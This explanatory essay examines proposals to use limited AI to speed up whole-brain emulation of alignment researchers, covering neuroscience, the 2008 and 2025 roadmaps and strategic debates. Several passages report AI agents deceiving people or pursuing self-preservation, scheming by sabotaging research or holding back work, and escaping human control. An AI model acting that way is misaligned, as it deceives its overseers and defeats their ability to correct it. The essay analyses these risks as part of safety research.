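# Using AI to Speed Up Whole-Brain Emulation of Alignment Researchers

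## What emulating an alignment researcher would involve

Whole-brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces the parts of a particular brain and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet managed it convincingly, even for a worm. Some people who worry about advanced AI have nonetheless proposed using a limited AI system to help scientists scan and model the brains of people who work on AI alignment. The copies, which advocates call uploads or emulated researchers, would run much faster than living brains and use the extra time to work out how to make more powerful AI systems safe.

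One version comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, examines the plan with him. The host explained that the plan is attractive because it would run alignment researchers faster, whereas the usual options are to slow AI progress down or make those researchers more productive.

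### The problem the copies would work on

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, and a trained system can end up pursuing something its developers didn't intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes scenarios and experiments in which AI agents deceive people or pursue goals that no operator gave them, such as self-preservation. People can find and fix such faults in a weak system, but a system more capable than its overseers might hide them or resist being fixed.

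The worry about timing is that superhuman AI could arrive before emulation does. The leading companies are already building agents that plan and act on their own, and if one of these reaches superhuman ability before anybody has solved alignment, there may be no second attempt. In the discussion of *Digital people could make AI safer*, a forum post, one contributor wrote that digital people seem a long way off, while advanced AI might be far off or very close. Someone conceded in reply that aiming for digital people is a bad plan if time is short. The proposal therefore relies on AI, the source of the danger, to speed up the work, because without a large speed-up the copies would probably arrive too late to matter. Advocates treat the work as a candidate pivotal task, meaning a limited job done with AI that changes whether humanity survives the arrival of superhuman AI.

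### Neurons, synapses and their numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. It receives them mostly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along another fibre, the axon. Each outgoing signal is a spike, or action potential, a jump in the voltage across the cell's outer membrane that lasts about a millisecond. The axon meets another neuron at a synapse, which has a gap that Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts at 20 to 30 nanometres. At the great majority of synapses, according to the review *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity*, the spike makes the first neuron release chemicals called neurotransmitters rather than crossing the gap itself. These chemicals act on receptors, proteins in the second neuron's membrane that turn the chemical signal back into an electrical one. Depending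 on the type of receptor, the second neuron becomes more or less likely to fire a spike.

Receptors belong to a larger family of membrane proteins, some of which start spikes, end them or control the release of neurotransmitter. Davidad bets that at least dozens of these proteins differ in ways that affect how a brain processes information, such as how fast they act or which ions they respond to. If he is right, two synapses of identical shape can behave differently. Neuromodulators such as dopamine also alter the behaviour of many neurons at once, and some glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affect how synapses work.

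Synapses also strengthen or weaken according to how active their neurons are, which is called plasticity. Live Science's *The brain can store nearly 10 times more data than previously thought* describes this strengthening as what lets people retain new information. The scan has to capture the current strength of each synapse, because those strengths hold at least part of a person's memories. The running model also has to keep changing its synapses. If it reproduced only the fast electrical activity, the emulated researcher could not learn or remember new results.

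The number of cells in a human brain is less certain than the usual figures suggest. For decades textbooks gave 100 billion neurons and a trillion glia. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, review the newer counts that lowered the figure for glia to fewer than 100 billion. The now standard figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, whose data Goriely (2024) reexamined in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. The mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the mean. A later study applied the same method to five elderly women and found a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely concludes that nobody knows the number. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*,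 defends the standard figure, although the lower count came from his own group. The disagreement matters little for emulation, because on either count a human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, which has about 140,000.

Synapse counts are less certain. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* provides the best direct measurement, an average of 164 trillion in five young male brains, but it covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives about 150 trillion, based on some 20 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each. That leaves out most of the brain's neurons, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* reports no convincing estimate of synaptic density elsewhere. Some sources get 700 trillion by multiplying 7,000 by the number of neurons in the whole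 brain, which assumes that neurons in every region have as many connections as those in the cortex. AI Impacts suspects an error there and gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate of about 100 trillion.

### From a brain to a running copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent description of the work. The sequence it describes starts with recordings of neurons' activity in the living brain, which are later used to fit and test the model. In people, such recordings cover almost none of the brain, so emulating a researcher would depend mainly on the steps after death. The first is preservation, in which technicians fix the brain chemically to lock its structure in place before it decays. A delay before fixing may not matter much for synapse counts. The neocortex study also included the brains of five large animals (a dog,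 a cow and three pigs) left unfixed for two days in mortuary-like conditions, and synapse density fell by a statistically insignificant 3.9%. But synapse counts are a crude test, since an emulation may also need the proteins inside synapses. Liu and Writer, who wrote an explanatory video on the subject, point out that preservation gets harder with each additional kind of information the emulation needs.

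Researchers next cut the fixed brain into sections, often tens of nanometres thick, and image each one. The finest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across, so Schons puts the necessary resolution at 10 to 20 nanometres in every direction. Electron microscopes can reach that resolution. They show synapses well but reveal very little about which proteins the synapses contain. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and it preserves labels on particular proteins.

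This process destroys the brain, and methods that spare it are far too coarse. Functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre over one to three seconds. Liu and Writer mention engineered microorganisms that might record a living brain from inside, but call the idea extremely speculative. With present methods, an alignment researcher could supply a scan only after death. The proposal therefore needs people who have agreed to preservation and happen to die in the relevant years, or volunteers willing to end their biological lives for it.

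The next step is to turn the images into a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Software traces each neuron from section to section, a process called segmentation, and makes two kinds of mistake, breaking one neuron into pieces or fusing two into one. Human proofreaders correct these mistakes, and Schons describes their work as by far the most labour-intensive part of mapping a brain.

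A connectome does not show how strongly or quickly each synapse acts, or with what effect. Inferring these properties from the scan is called structure-to-function mapping. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who appears in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, infers from this that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. In a small transparent animal, researchers can supply some of the missing information by recording the living animal's neurons and fitting the model to the recordings. In people, recordings of individual neurons usually cover only hundreds of cells. To emulate a human researcher, scientists would therefore have to infer nearly every neuron's behaviour from its preserved structure,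 using rules learned from other brains.

Nobody yet knows how much an emulation would need beyond a good map of the brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, each recognisable from its shape, in which case a good map would provide most of what an emulation needs. Davidad thinks this unlikely, because he expects much of what a person remembers to lie in the relative densities of receptors at synapses. He allows that synapse size might be a good enough proxy for these densities, but says that would be extremely lucky.

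Running the model means repeatedly computing each neuron's state from its inputs. It also requires a substitute for the rest of the world that supplies light, sound and bodily signals such as hormones, and turns neural activity into language or movement. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation must include the body. An emulated alignment researcher might get by with little more than a text interface, but a mind cut off from its usual bodily signals may not think as it did before, and no human emulation exists to test this on.

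Last, someone has to check that the result is the same person. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two tests for brain models in general: whether the model predicts neural activity that its builders held back, and whether its behaviour in a simulated or robotic body matches the original's. The first test is close to useless for a dead researcher whose neurons nobody recorded. That leaves behaviour, which colleagues could test by probing the copy's memories, habits of reasoning and technical judgement in conversation. The field has no agreed standard even for animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues set aside questions of personality preservation. Jeffrey Brown, another of the McGovern Institute's doctoral students, warns of people ceding their health or agency to a digital model that is not really them. For the alignment proposal, the philosophical question of identity matters somewhat less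 than the practical one, because a copy that is in some deep sense a different person could still do the research if it kept the original's abilities and values.

### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from the 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which established the field's terminology. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail.

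A language model trained on someone's diary can reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An alignment researcher's papers and forum posts have the same limitation. A model trained on them would be vastly cheaper than an emulation and might be quite useful, but it would be likely to fail in situations unlike anything in the text.

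A simulation of a generic brain also falls short. Its neurons may be realistic, but they are connected according to statistical rules, so the simulation doesn't reproduce any particular individual's brain. Schons notes that researchers modelling rodent brains still have to assume the connections this way, because the largest imaged sample of rodent brain is about a cubic millimetre.

The line between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because of the phrase "at some chosen level". Liu and Writer cite a 2021 study in which a small artificial neural network reproduced the firing of a single biological neuron with over 99% accuracy. A brain model built from such networks would emulate the wiring between neurons but only simulate what happens inside each one. Whether that would be good enough to emulate a person is an empirical question.

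The case for trusting an uploaded researcher rests on this distinction. The dialogue's host suggests that a copy derived from a human might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model does. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes the related argument that a faithful emulation would try to protect its original, but accepts that some ways of running the copy could break that loyalty. Any such guarantee can only be as good as the emulation, so it would not extend to an imitation that reproduced the researcher's manner through different underlying causes.

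### A predictor instead of an agent

Using AI to solve the problem of untrustworthy AI is circular. The usual answer is to use a system that isn't an agent, meaning it doesn't have goals or make plans and act to carry them out. A non-agentic predictor only answers questions with probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose one called Scientist AI. It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and a component that uses those theories to answer questions, both with explicit uncertainty. They suggest it could help human researchers speed up science, including AI safety.

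In an emulation project, a technician might give a predictive model two fragments from neighbouring images and get back the probability that they belong to the same neuron. The technician might also ask it to predict a synapse's strength from its size and receptors. People would decide how to use the predictions. An agent told to produce a working emulation would instead choose its own steps, which might include ordering equipment, running experiments and acquiring more computers, and a badly specified goal could cause harm at any step. The predictor's safety depends partly on its users, because connecting it to a program that automatically carries out its suggestions creates something close to an agent.

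The drawback of this caution is that a predictor cannot fix tissue or run a microscope, and it cannot make up for measurements nobody has taken. If no experiment has related receptor densities to synaptic strength in human neurons, a well-calibrated predictor will give a wide range of possible strengths for a particular synapse. This could be a serious limit. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the findings of Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A participant in the davidad dialogue likewise listed physical construction, running experiments, and figuring out what the model is missing among the main things that slow the work.

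## Strategic arguments for uploading researchers first

The case for uploading alignment researchers before anyone builds superhuman AI depends on a strict standard for what counts as helping. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, calls an action that meets this standard a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers had narrowed the term to good events that decisively secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

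The definition of "pivotal" is strict so that people don't stretch it, since almost any project can help with AI safety through some chain of effects. Someone seeking a grant could argue that a paper on robotic trucks matters because job losses slow the economy, a slower economy makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Funders who accept such arguments end up paying for research that universities would have done anyway. Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards dealt until an ace turns up, where a black ace is a disastrous superintelligence and a red ace is a good one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but wouldn't qualify.

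### Fifty researchers at 10,000 to 1

In one of Arbital's worked examples, a limited AI can build molecular nanotechnology (machinery assembled molecule by molecule), but its designers have restricted it from modelling human minds in great detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The AI works out how to do this without simulating whole human brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

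Together the fifty uploads would put in 500,000 researcher-years per calendar year (50 × 10,000). A government could in principle get the same total by hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers, but each would have only that one year to follow a line of thought, while each upload would have 10,000 years in sequence. An upload could do a century of work in less than four days. Most of the value in the example comes from this long sequence, which leaves plenty of time for checking. However, the figure of 10,000 is only an assumption, and the total overstates how much research the uploads would do, because research isn't all thinking. If an uploaded researcher needed to train an AI model for one day to test an idea, the upload would experience a 27-year wait.

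In the example, the uploads would still have to solve alignment and, in Arbital's words, "might not succeed in doing so". Uploading counts as pivotal anyway because it changes what mainly determines success. The fifty researchers go from racing the rest of the world at equal speed to having practically unlimited time.

People disagree about whether time is what alignment researchers lack. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one person thought that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that the same community would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end of the hundred years. The second commenter still saw promise in uploading, but mainly because it should let people upgrade the uploads as well as speed them up. The disagreement seems to depend on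 whether researchers can tell when they are wrong. Extra centuries help a lot if patient checking exposes mistakes, but much less if the whole group has the same blind spot, as fifty people from one small field might well have.

### Whether uploads would be one input among many

Arbital tests whether an argument is strained by asking whether the proposed act only adds to a large pool with many other inputs. Its example of failure is an oracle, a question-answering AI, that searches for proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A machine verifies each proof and then discards it, so that nobody can be manipulated by reading it, and the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a device might advance mathematics, and mathematics might help with alignment, but many other things advance mathematics too. Uploads supposedly pass the test because none would exist without the limited AI.

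I don't think being the only uploads is enough. The theorem oracle might also be the only one of its kind, and it fails because of what it contributes to. Uploads contribute alignment research, and if the alternative is a few hundred people working at ordinary speed, 500,000 researcher-years would far exceed everything else. But if AI systems are also doing alignment research, uploads would be adding to a large amount of work already being done quickly.

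The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined that possibility in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. His goal is an AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He expects that AI systems capable of escaping human control could also do research at that level. An AI that could deliver uploads might therefore be able to do the uploads' job, in which case scanning anyone's brain would be an unnecessary expense.

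An AI could be capable of alignment research without being trustworthy enough to do it. Carlsmith worries about scheming, where an AI covertly pursues power and sabotages its research or holds back its best work. He also points out that some research is much easier to check than the rest. People can see whether a benchmark score went up, and they have a good record of judging experimental science, which he takes to include neuroscience. They have a much worse record with what he calls conceptual research, including some alignment research, where the only way to evaluate a claim is to think about it.

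This distinction suggests a better argument for the detour than the one on Arbital. People could ask an AI they only partly trust for neuroscience, check its answers by experiment, and leave the conceptual work to copies of humans. Uploads would then be special because they would be the only fast researchers whose motives people had independent reason to trust. But people would also need a way to check the finished emulation, and no agreed test exists even for animals. Carlsmith uses the same distinction to argue for automating the checkable, empirical part of alignment research first, then using the results to make the rest safe to automate. If that works, uploads are just one input among many. They would be special only if automated alignment research fails or nobody can trust it.

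### Bostrom on which should come first

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the world would be safer if brain emulations arrived before AI built by other means. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists three supposed advantages of emulations and his doubts about each. The first is that people understand human performance better than an AI's, but they have less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable. The second is that emulations would inherit human values, but preserving those values might take higher fidelity than producing a useful worker, and humans often aren't very nice. The third is that the transition might be slower, which could allow better control, but a slower transition also makes it more likely that several groups share power at the end,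 which Bostrom counted as a drawback. Beyond Bostrom's doubts, *Superintelligence 27* adds that it isn't clear an emulation transition would be slower.

Developing emulation first also means going through two dangerous transitions, since somebody will probably still build AI afterwards. The second transition should be less explosive, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast when AI arrived. The AI would probably also be easier to control, because the gap between it and its controllers would be smaller.

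Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulations carries 10%. Emulating first is then safer only if the later AI transition carries a risk below about 22%, because 10% plus 22% of the remaining 90% is about 30%. On this summary, Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition but that its effect on the total risk across both is unclear. He thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who doubt that humans will solve the control problem unaided, and for those who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

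Bostrom also had reservations about the path to emulation. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that a cruder process would probably produce a distorted, roughly human mind before a faithful copy was possible, and that even earlier the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, which is modelled loosely on the brain. In a 2017 comparison of routes to human-level AI, Eth reported that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* rests on a similar worry about by-products. Bostrom suggested that the most attractive first step might be to enhance human biological cognition, perhaps through genetic engineering.

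### Davidad's plan, MIRI and Carlsmith

Davidad estimated that his plan for uploading researchers would take about 15 years and cost about $500 billion. He presented the plan in a ten-minute talk at a Foresight Institute workshop, then discussed it in a 2023 LessWrong dialogue with its host, who posts as jacobjacob; Anders Sandberg, who had helped organise the workshop; and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI.

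In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad described a project that would begin with organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record a living organoid's neurons, then slice and scan it and test whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recorded activity. Once they could predict activity from structure, they would apply the method to a preserved human brain, scanned by expansion microscopy on an industrial scale. Unlike the Arbital example, in which a single AI delivers the uploads, people would run this project and use AI for particular jobs within it.

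The host compared the plan to Superalignment, OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment scientist, with copies of humans taking the automated scientist's place. Davidad was less hopeful than this comparison suggests. He wrote in the comments that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. By his account, Yudkowsky thinks this makes them useless for reducing the risk of extinction. Davidad was unsure, and thought such uploads might be enough if people could break hard problems into small pieces that need no new memories. But even with working memory, he did not think uploading "saves the world", which was partly why he was no longer pursuing it. The best-known version of the plan therefore lacks its designer's support as an answer to AI risk, though this doesn't show that the plan is technically wrong.

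Two of MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want smarter researchers, whereas the dialogue's host wanted faster ones. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* quotes MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, which reports that both believe people should not be attempting technical alignment at humanity's "current level of cognitive ability". They would rather enhance human cognition first, for instance through uploading, and have the smarter people work on alignment. As Carlsmith understands the plan, a global pause in AI development would come before the enhancement. A successful upload would at first be only faster, however. Making it smarter is a further research problem, and the modified mind might not keep the original's values.

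Carlsmith calls any such route "enhanced human labor" and treats it as a waystation, an intermediate goal from which safety should be easier to reach. Whole-brain emulation is the only form he knows of that isn't limited to the speed of biological brains and allows unlimited copying. Another waystation he mentions is a narrow "scientist AI" meant to help people reach emulation, which is very nearly the proposal discussed here.

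He is cautious about assuming that human motives are safe, though. People are comfortable living alongside other people largely because society limits what any individual can do. History offers little evidence that humans routinely turn down power when they have a good chance of seizing it, and uploads that think thousands of times faster might have such a chance. He also notes that humans are a poor fit for some safety designs, such as an AI that readily accepts being shut down or modified. An organisation running fifty uploads would therefore need safeguards against them too, even if every copy were perfectly faithful.

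Carlsmith also objects to the search for pivotal acts. He argues that people searching for them tend to assume disaster is the default and can overlook the possibility that many people making many modest improvements would be enough. He cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2022 that the risk can fall a great deal without any particular act being pivotal. If Christiano is right, uploading doesn't have to pass Arbital's test to be worth doing, but it does have to compete with cheaper improvements for money and people. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement, including using AI to speed it up, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on it.

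### The circularity objection

One commenter on the davidad dialogue doubted that uploads would be running by 2040, at least without help from AI powerful enough to make the whole strategy moot. Spelled out, the objection goes like this:

1. Emulating a person would take too long without AI, so AI has to do much of the science and engineering.
2. An AI that can do this work can do other work of similar difficulty, including work that would give the AI or its users dangerous amounts of power.
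3. Its developers therefore have to make it safe before there are any uploads to help them.
4. Even if they manage this, rivals can probably build something about as capable soon afterwards, and the rivals may be less careful.

If all of this is right, the uploads arrive after the danger they were meant to prevent. The second premise looks weakest, because it treats ability as a single quantity. In the dialogue, davidad ranked the parts of the project by how soon AI could speed them up. He put image processing first, and deep learning was already making a substantial difference there by 2017. He put managing the manufacture and repair of the microscopes last, which he thought would take abilities close to those of a superintelligence that can maintain a fleet of robots without human help. The objection is plainly wrong about image processing and quite possibly right about managing the microscopes.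 Much depends on how far down this list AI must speed up the work to make the schedule short enough.

Defenders can reply that narrow AI systems would be enough, but some narrow systems are still dangerous. The AI in the Arbital example is narrow in one respect: its designers keep it from modelling human minds, which should make it harder for it to manipulate its operators. But it can still design and deploy nanotechnology, so it could cause a catastrophe without understanding anybody's psychology. According to Arbital, most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities. Software that traces neurons through images is narrow in a much more reassuring sense, but it doesn't build microscopes, and it is unclear whether safe tools like this would save enough time.

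Another reply is to replace the agent with a non-agentic predictor, such as Scientist AI, and have people carry out the experiments. This answers part of the third premise, because a system without goals has no reason to deceive or resist its operators. Some people doubt that such a system could do the job. Carlsmith describes a view on which any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would be a schemer by default. He doesn't examine the arguments in depth, but notes that they imply strong predictions about which kinds of science are impossible without scheming. He also thinks it's unclear whether research requires an AI with long-term goals, since each system could work on a limited task with a short-term target. That seems right to me for tasks like estimating the strength of a particular synapse, which don't obviously require long-term goals.

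The predictor still leaves the slow physical work to people, and it does not address the fourth premise. A predictor good enough to transform neuroscience would be evidence that machines can do science at that level, and a competitor could add goals and tools to a similar model. The careful group might then be overtaken even if it built nothing dangerous itself.

The remaining reply is to stop developing dangerous AI first, as MIRI's leaders want. It is the only one of the three that deals with rivals. Carlsmith lists a possible compromise, a global moratorium on autonomous general agents that would exempt more tool-like AI, so a predictor could keep helping with emulation. The halt would have to last until the uploads were built and had finished their work, which would take 15 years or more on davidad's estimate. Carlsmith expects that using AI to reach emulation would reduce the need for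 a very long pause, but that most versions of the plan would still require significant restraint.

A halt that long also weakens the original reason for uploading. If governments can stop dangerous AI for decades, ordinary researchers have decades to work too, and slower kinds of enhancement become practical. Uploads would still be worth having if the problem is too hard for unenhanced people, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but then speed alone wouldn't be enough. The proposal makes most sense if the halt is long enough for an AI-assisted emulation project but too short for human researchers to finish the alignment work without uploads. Such a halt is not absurd to hope for, but it is a narrower case than advocates usually describe.

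### Solving alignment and stopping rivals

Even if the uploads write down a correct method for building safe superintelligence, another company or government could still build an unsafe one. Carlsmith describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. Better safety research widens the range for developers who use it. A developer who hasn't heard of the method, doesn't believe it or doesn't want to spend the resources it requires can still push its frontier beyond its safety range.

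A rival might not use the uploads' safe design because it could be slower to train or less capable, and using it might mean losing a race. The rival might also suspect a trick, since the advice would come from uploads controlled by a competitor. It might be unable to check the argument, particularly if the uploads had spent the equivalent of centuries developing it. One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* said that a fully effective safety strategy already exists, which is for nobody to build strong AI, but that not everyone will follow it. The commenter saw no reason to expect everyone to adopt whatever the uploads came up with.

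Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts has separate entries for uploading people and for preventing hostile superintelligences from arising. Uploading people would lead to the second only if somebody acted on what the uploads found. The group that made them could use their method to build an aligned superintelligence before its rivals built anything comparable, then rely on that system to keep those rivals in check. The time available for this depends on the group's lead. A six-month lead would give each upload 5,000 years of thought at Arbital's speed, but only five years if the emulations ran ten times faster than a biological brain. *Superintelligence 27* includes Bostrom's suggestion that emulation would lengthen the leader's advantage and so might let it develop AI with little disturbance from others. The group would be asking the rest of the world to accept its superintelligence as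 a guardian, and the same commenter on the davidad dialogue asked whether people were really willing to make a plan like that their default.

The group could instead publish the method and try to make it cheap. A rival that understands the danger has a selfish reason to adopt a cheap fix, because an AI that escapes its control would threaten the rival too. The uploads might also find better ways to demonstrate the danger or to verify that other developers are keeping an agreement. Those results would help governments enforce limits, but governments would still have to agree to the limits, and diplomats and inspectors would work at ordinary human speed.

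## The 2008 roadmap and its 2025 revision

Whether AI could deliver emulated researchers in time depends on what work remains. For most of the past two decades, the fullest list of that work was in *Whole Brain Emulation* by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). The report grew out of a two-day meeting at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007, where specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology discussed what emulating a human brain would require. They deferred questions of ethics, consciousness and personal identity. Sandberg and Bostrom then combined an earlier white paper with the participants' additions and described the result as a first draft.

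The 2008 roadmap follows a standard set by Nick Szabo, who argued that anyone proposing an untested technology should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. He thought that without such a list, nobody should rely on the proposal for an important decision. The roadmap is therefore both a plan for achieving emulation and a list of ways it could fail.

### Copying without understanding

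Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that scientists could copy a brain without a theory of how it thinks. They would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. Software that emulates an old computer works similarly. It reproduces what the processor and memory do without simulating the electronics underneath, and it runs old programs correctly even if the emulator's author doesn't know how those programs work.

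Suppose the brain combines an object's colour and shape into one concept by making many neurons fire in rhythm. A correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if its builders didn't know the rhythm mattered. But according to Sandberg and Bostrom, builders still need theories of neurons and synapses to know what to measure, and some idea of what the whole brain does to tell whether the copy is working.

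The hypothesis also requires scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on details at much smaller scales. An engineer can predict a computer's logic without tracking its electric currents, but a turbulent fluid can't be predicted this way because small eddies change the large ones. The brain might be like either. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes matter. But brains work despite a lot of internal noise, and an emulation only has to behave as the original might have behaved with slightly different noise. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no suitable scale exists.

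They also rank degrees of success. A functional emulation would sleep and wake like a human brain, and a species-generic emulation would behave and learn like a typical human. An individual emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. They rank an emulation that can do every task in some human job above these, and the alignment proposal needs this degree of success. They say little about how to reach it because they considered it poorly understood and hard to test.

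### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, one of the participants, proposed a series of levels of detail at which a model could represent the brain. The coarsest levels need little computing power but a great deal of understanding, since the programmer has to know what each region does. Finer levels involve simpler physics but need enormous amounts of data and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory and processing speed, in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second), that each level would need for a human brain, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy them. The earlier of the two dates for processing assumes that prices fall as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the later assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers.

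| Level | What the model represents | Memory in terabytes (year affordable) | Processing in FLOPS (years affordable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 0.00003 (already by 2008) | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 (already by 2008) | 10¹⁵ (2008–2023) |
| 4 | Individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 8,000 (2019) | 10¹⁸ (2019–2042) |
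| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 (2019) | 10²² (2033–2068) |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ (2029) | 10²⁵ (2044–2087) |
| 7 | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10⁷ (2034) | 10²⁶ (2048–2093) |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ (2038) | 10²⁷ (2052–2100) |
| 9 | Also where the complexes sit in the cell | 10⁹ (2043) | 10³⁰ (2063–2119) |
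| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ (2069) | 10⁴³ (2111–2201) |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate |

In an informal poll, the participants' consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations might need some elements from level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, and that a full account of what neurons compute would probably take level 6 or deeper.

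Level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slower trend, that holds only with a much bigger budget, since level 5 becomes possible in 2049 for $1 billion but not until 2068 for $1 million.

The figures are rough in other ways. For level 4, the listed inputs are 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations per synapse and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOPS rather than the stated 10¹⁸. But 10¹⁵ is probably about ten times too many synapses, so the two errors roughly cancel. A factor of ten would move the date by only four to six years anyway. A more important limitation is that the dates cover only the computer, not getting the data to run on it.

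### Scanning, translation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom sort the work into three groups of requirements. Scanning includes preserving the brain and imaging it. Translation, which includes tracing the cells and estimating how their synapses act, turns the images into a model. Simulation needs memory, processors, fast connections between them, and a virtual body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the body and surroundings to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

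*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) treated scanning as mostly a matter of scale. At the resolution its workshop participants favoured, 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, a human brain contains more than 10²¹ three-dimensional pixels. A thousand electron microscopes with a thousand beams each could image it in under four years, if only a tenth of the volume needed the full resolution. No such microscope existed, but the participants thought one could be built within ten years. Slicing the brain would take 3.5 years with a thousand slicing machines, each ten times faster than the prototype of the day.

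Sandberg and Bostrom worried more about translation. They called estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood problem. One reason was that some synapses are "silent" because they lack a particular receptor, but look the same as working synapses in an electron micrograph, so no software can tell them apart from the image alone. Another was that some studies of one type of cortical neuron had found a link between its shape and its firing pattern, while another study had not. They added that such links might also differ between species.

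They also noted that these problems had the weakest support. The computer industry would make faster chips whether or not anyone cared about emulation, but few people had a reason to work on reading function from scans.

The 2008 roadmap's milestones begin with test cases where scientists already know the right answer, followed by a demonstration that a scan reveals all the relevant functional properties. The next milestones are emulations of small circuits, a worm, an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and a person. At the insect stage, researchers would test memory by training the animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately.

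### The 2025 report

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 as the first stocktaking on this scale in almost 20 years. Its authors are Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, who works at the Allen Institute. Zanichelli and colleagues began in November 2024, posted a preprint in October 2025 and finished in January 2026. Anders Sandberg and Ken Hayworth, who had both taken part in the earlier roadmap, were among the outside experts who contributed. (A group connected with Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, has planned its own update of the 2008 document.)

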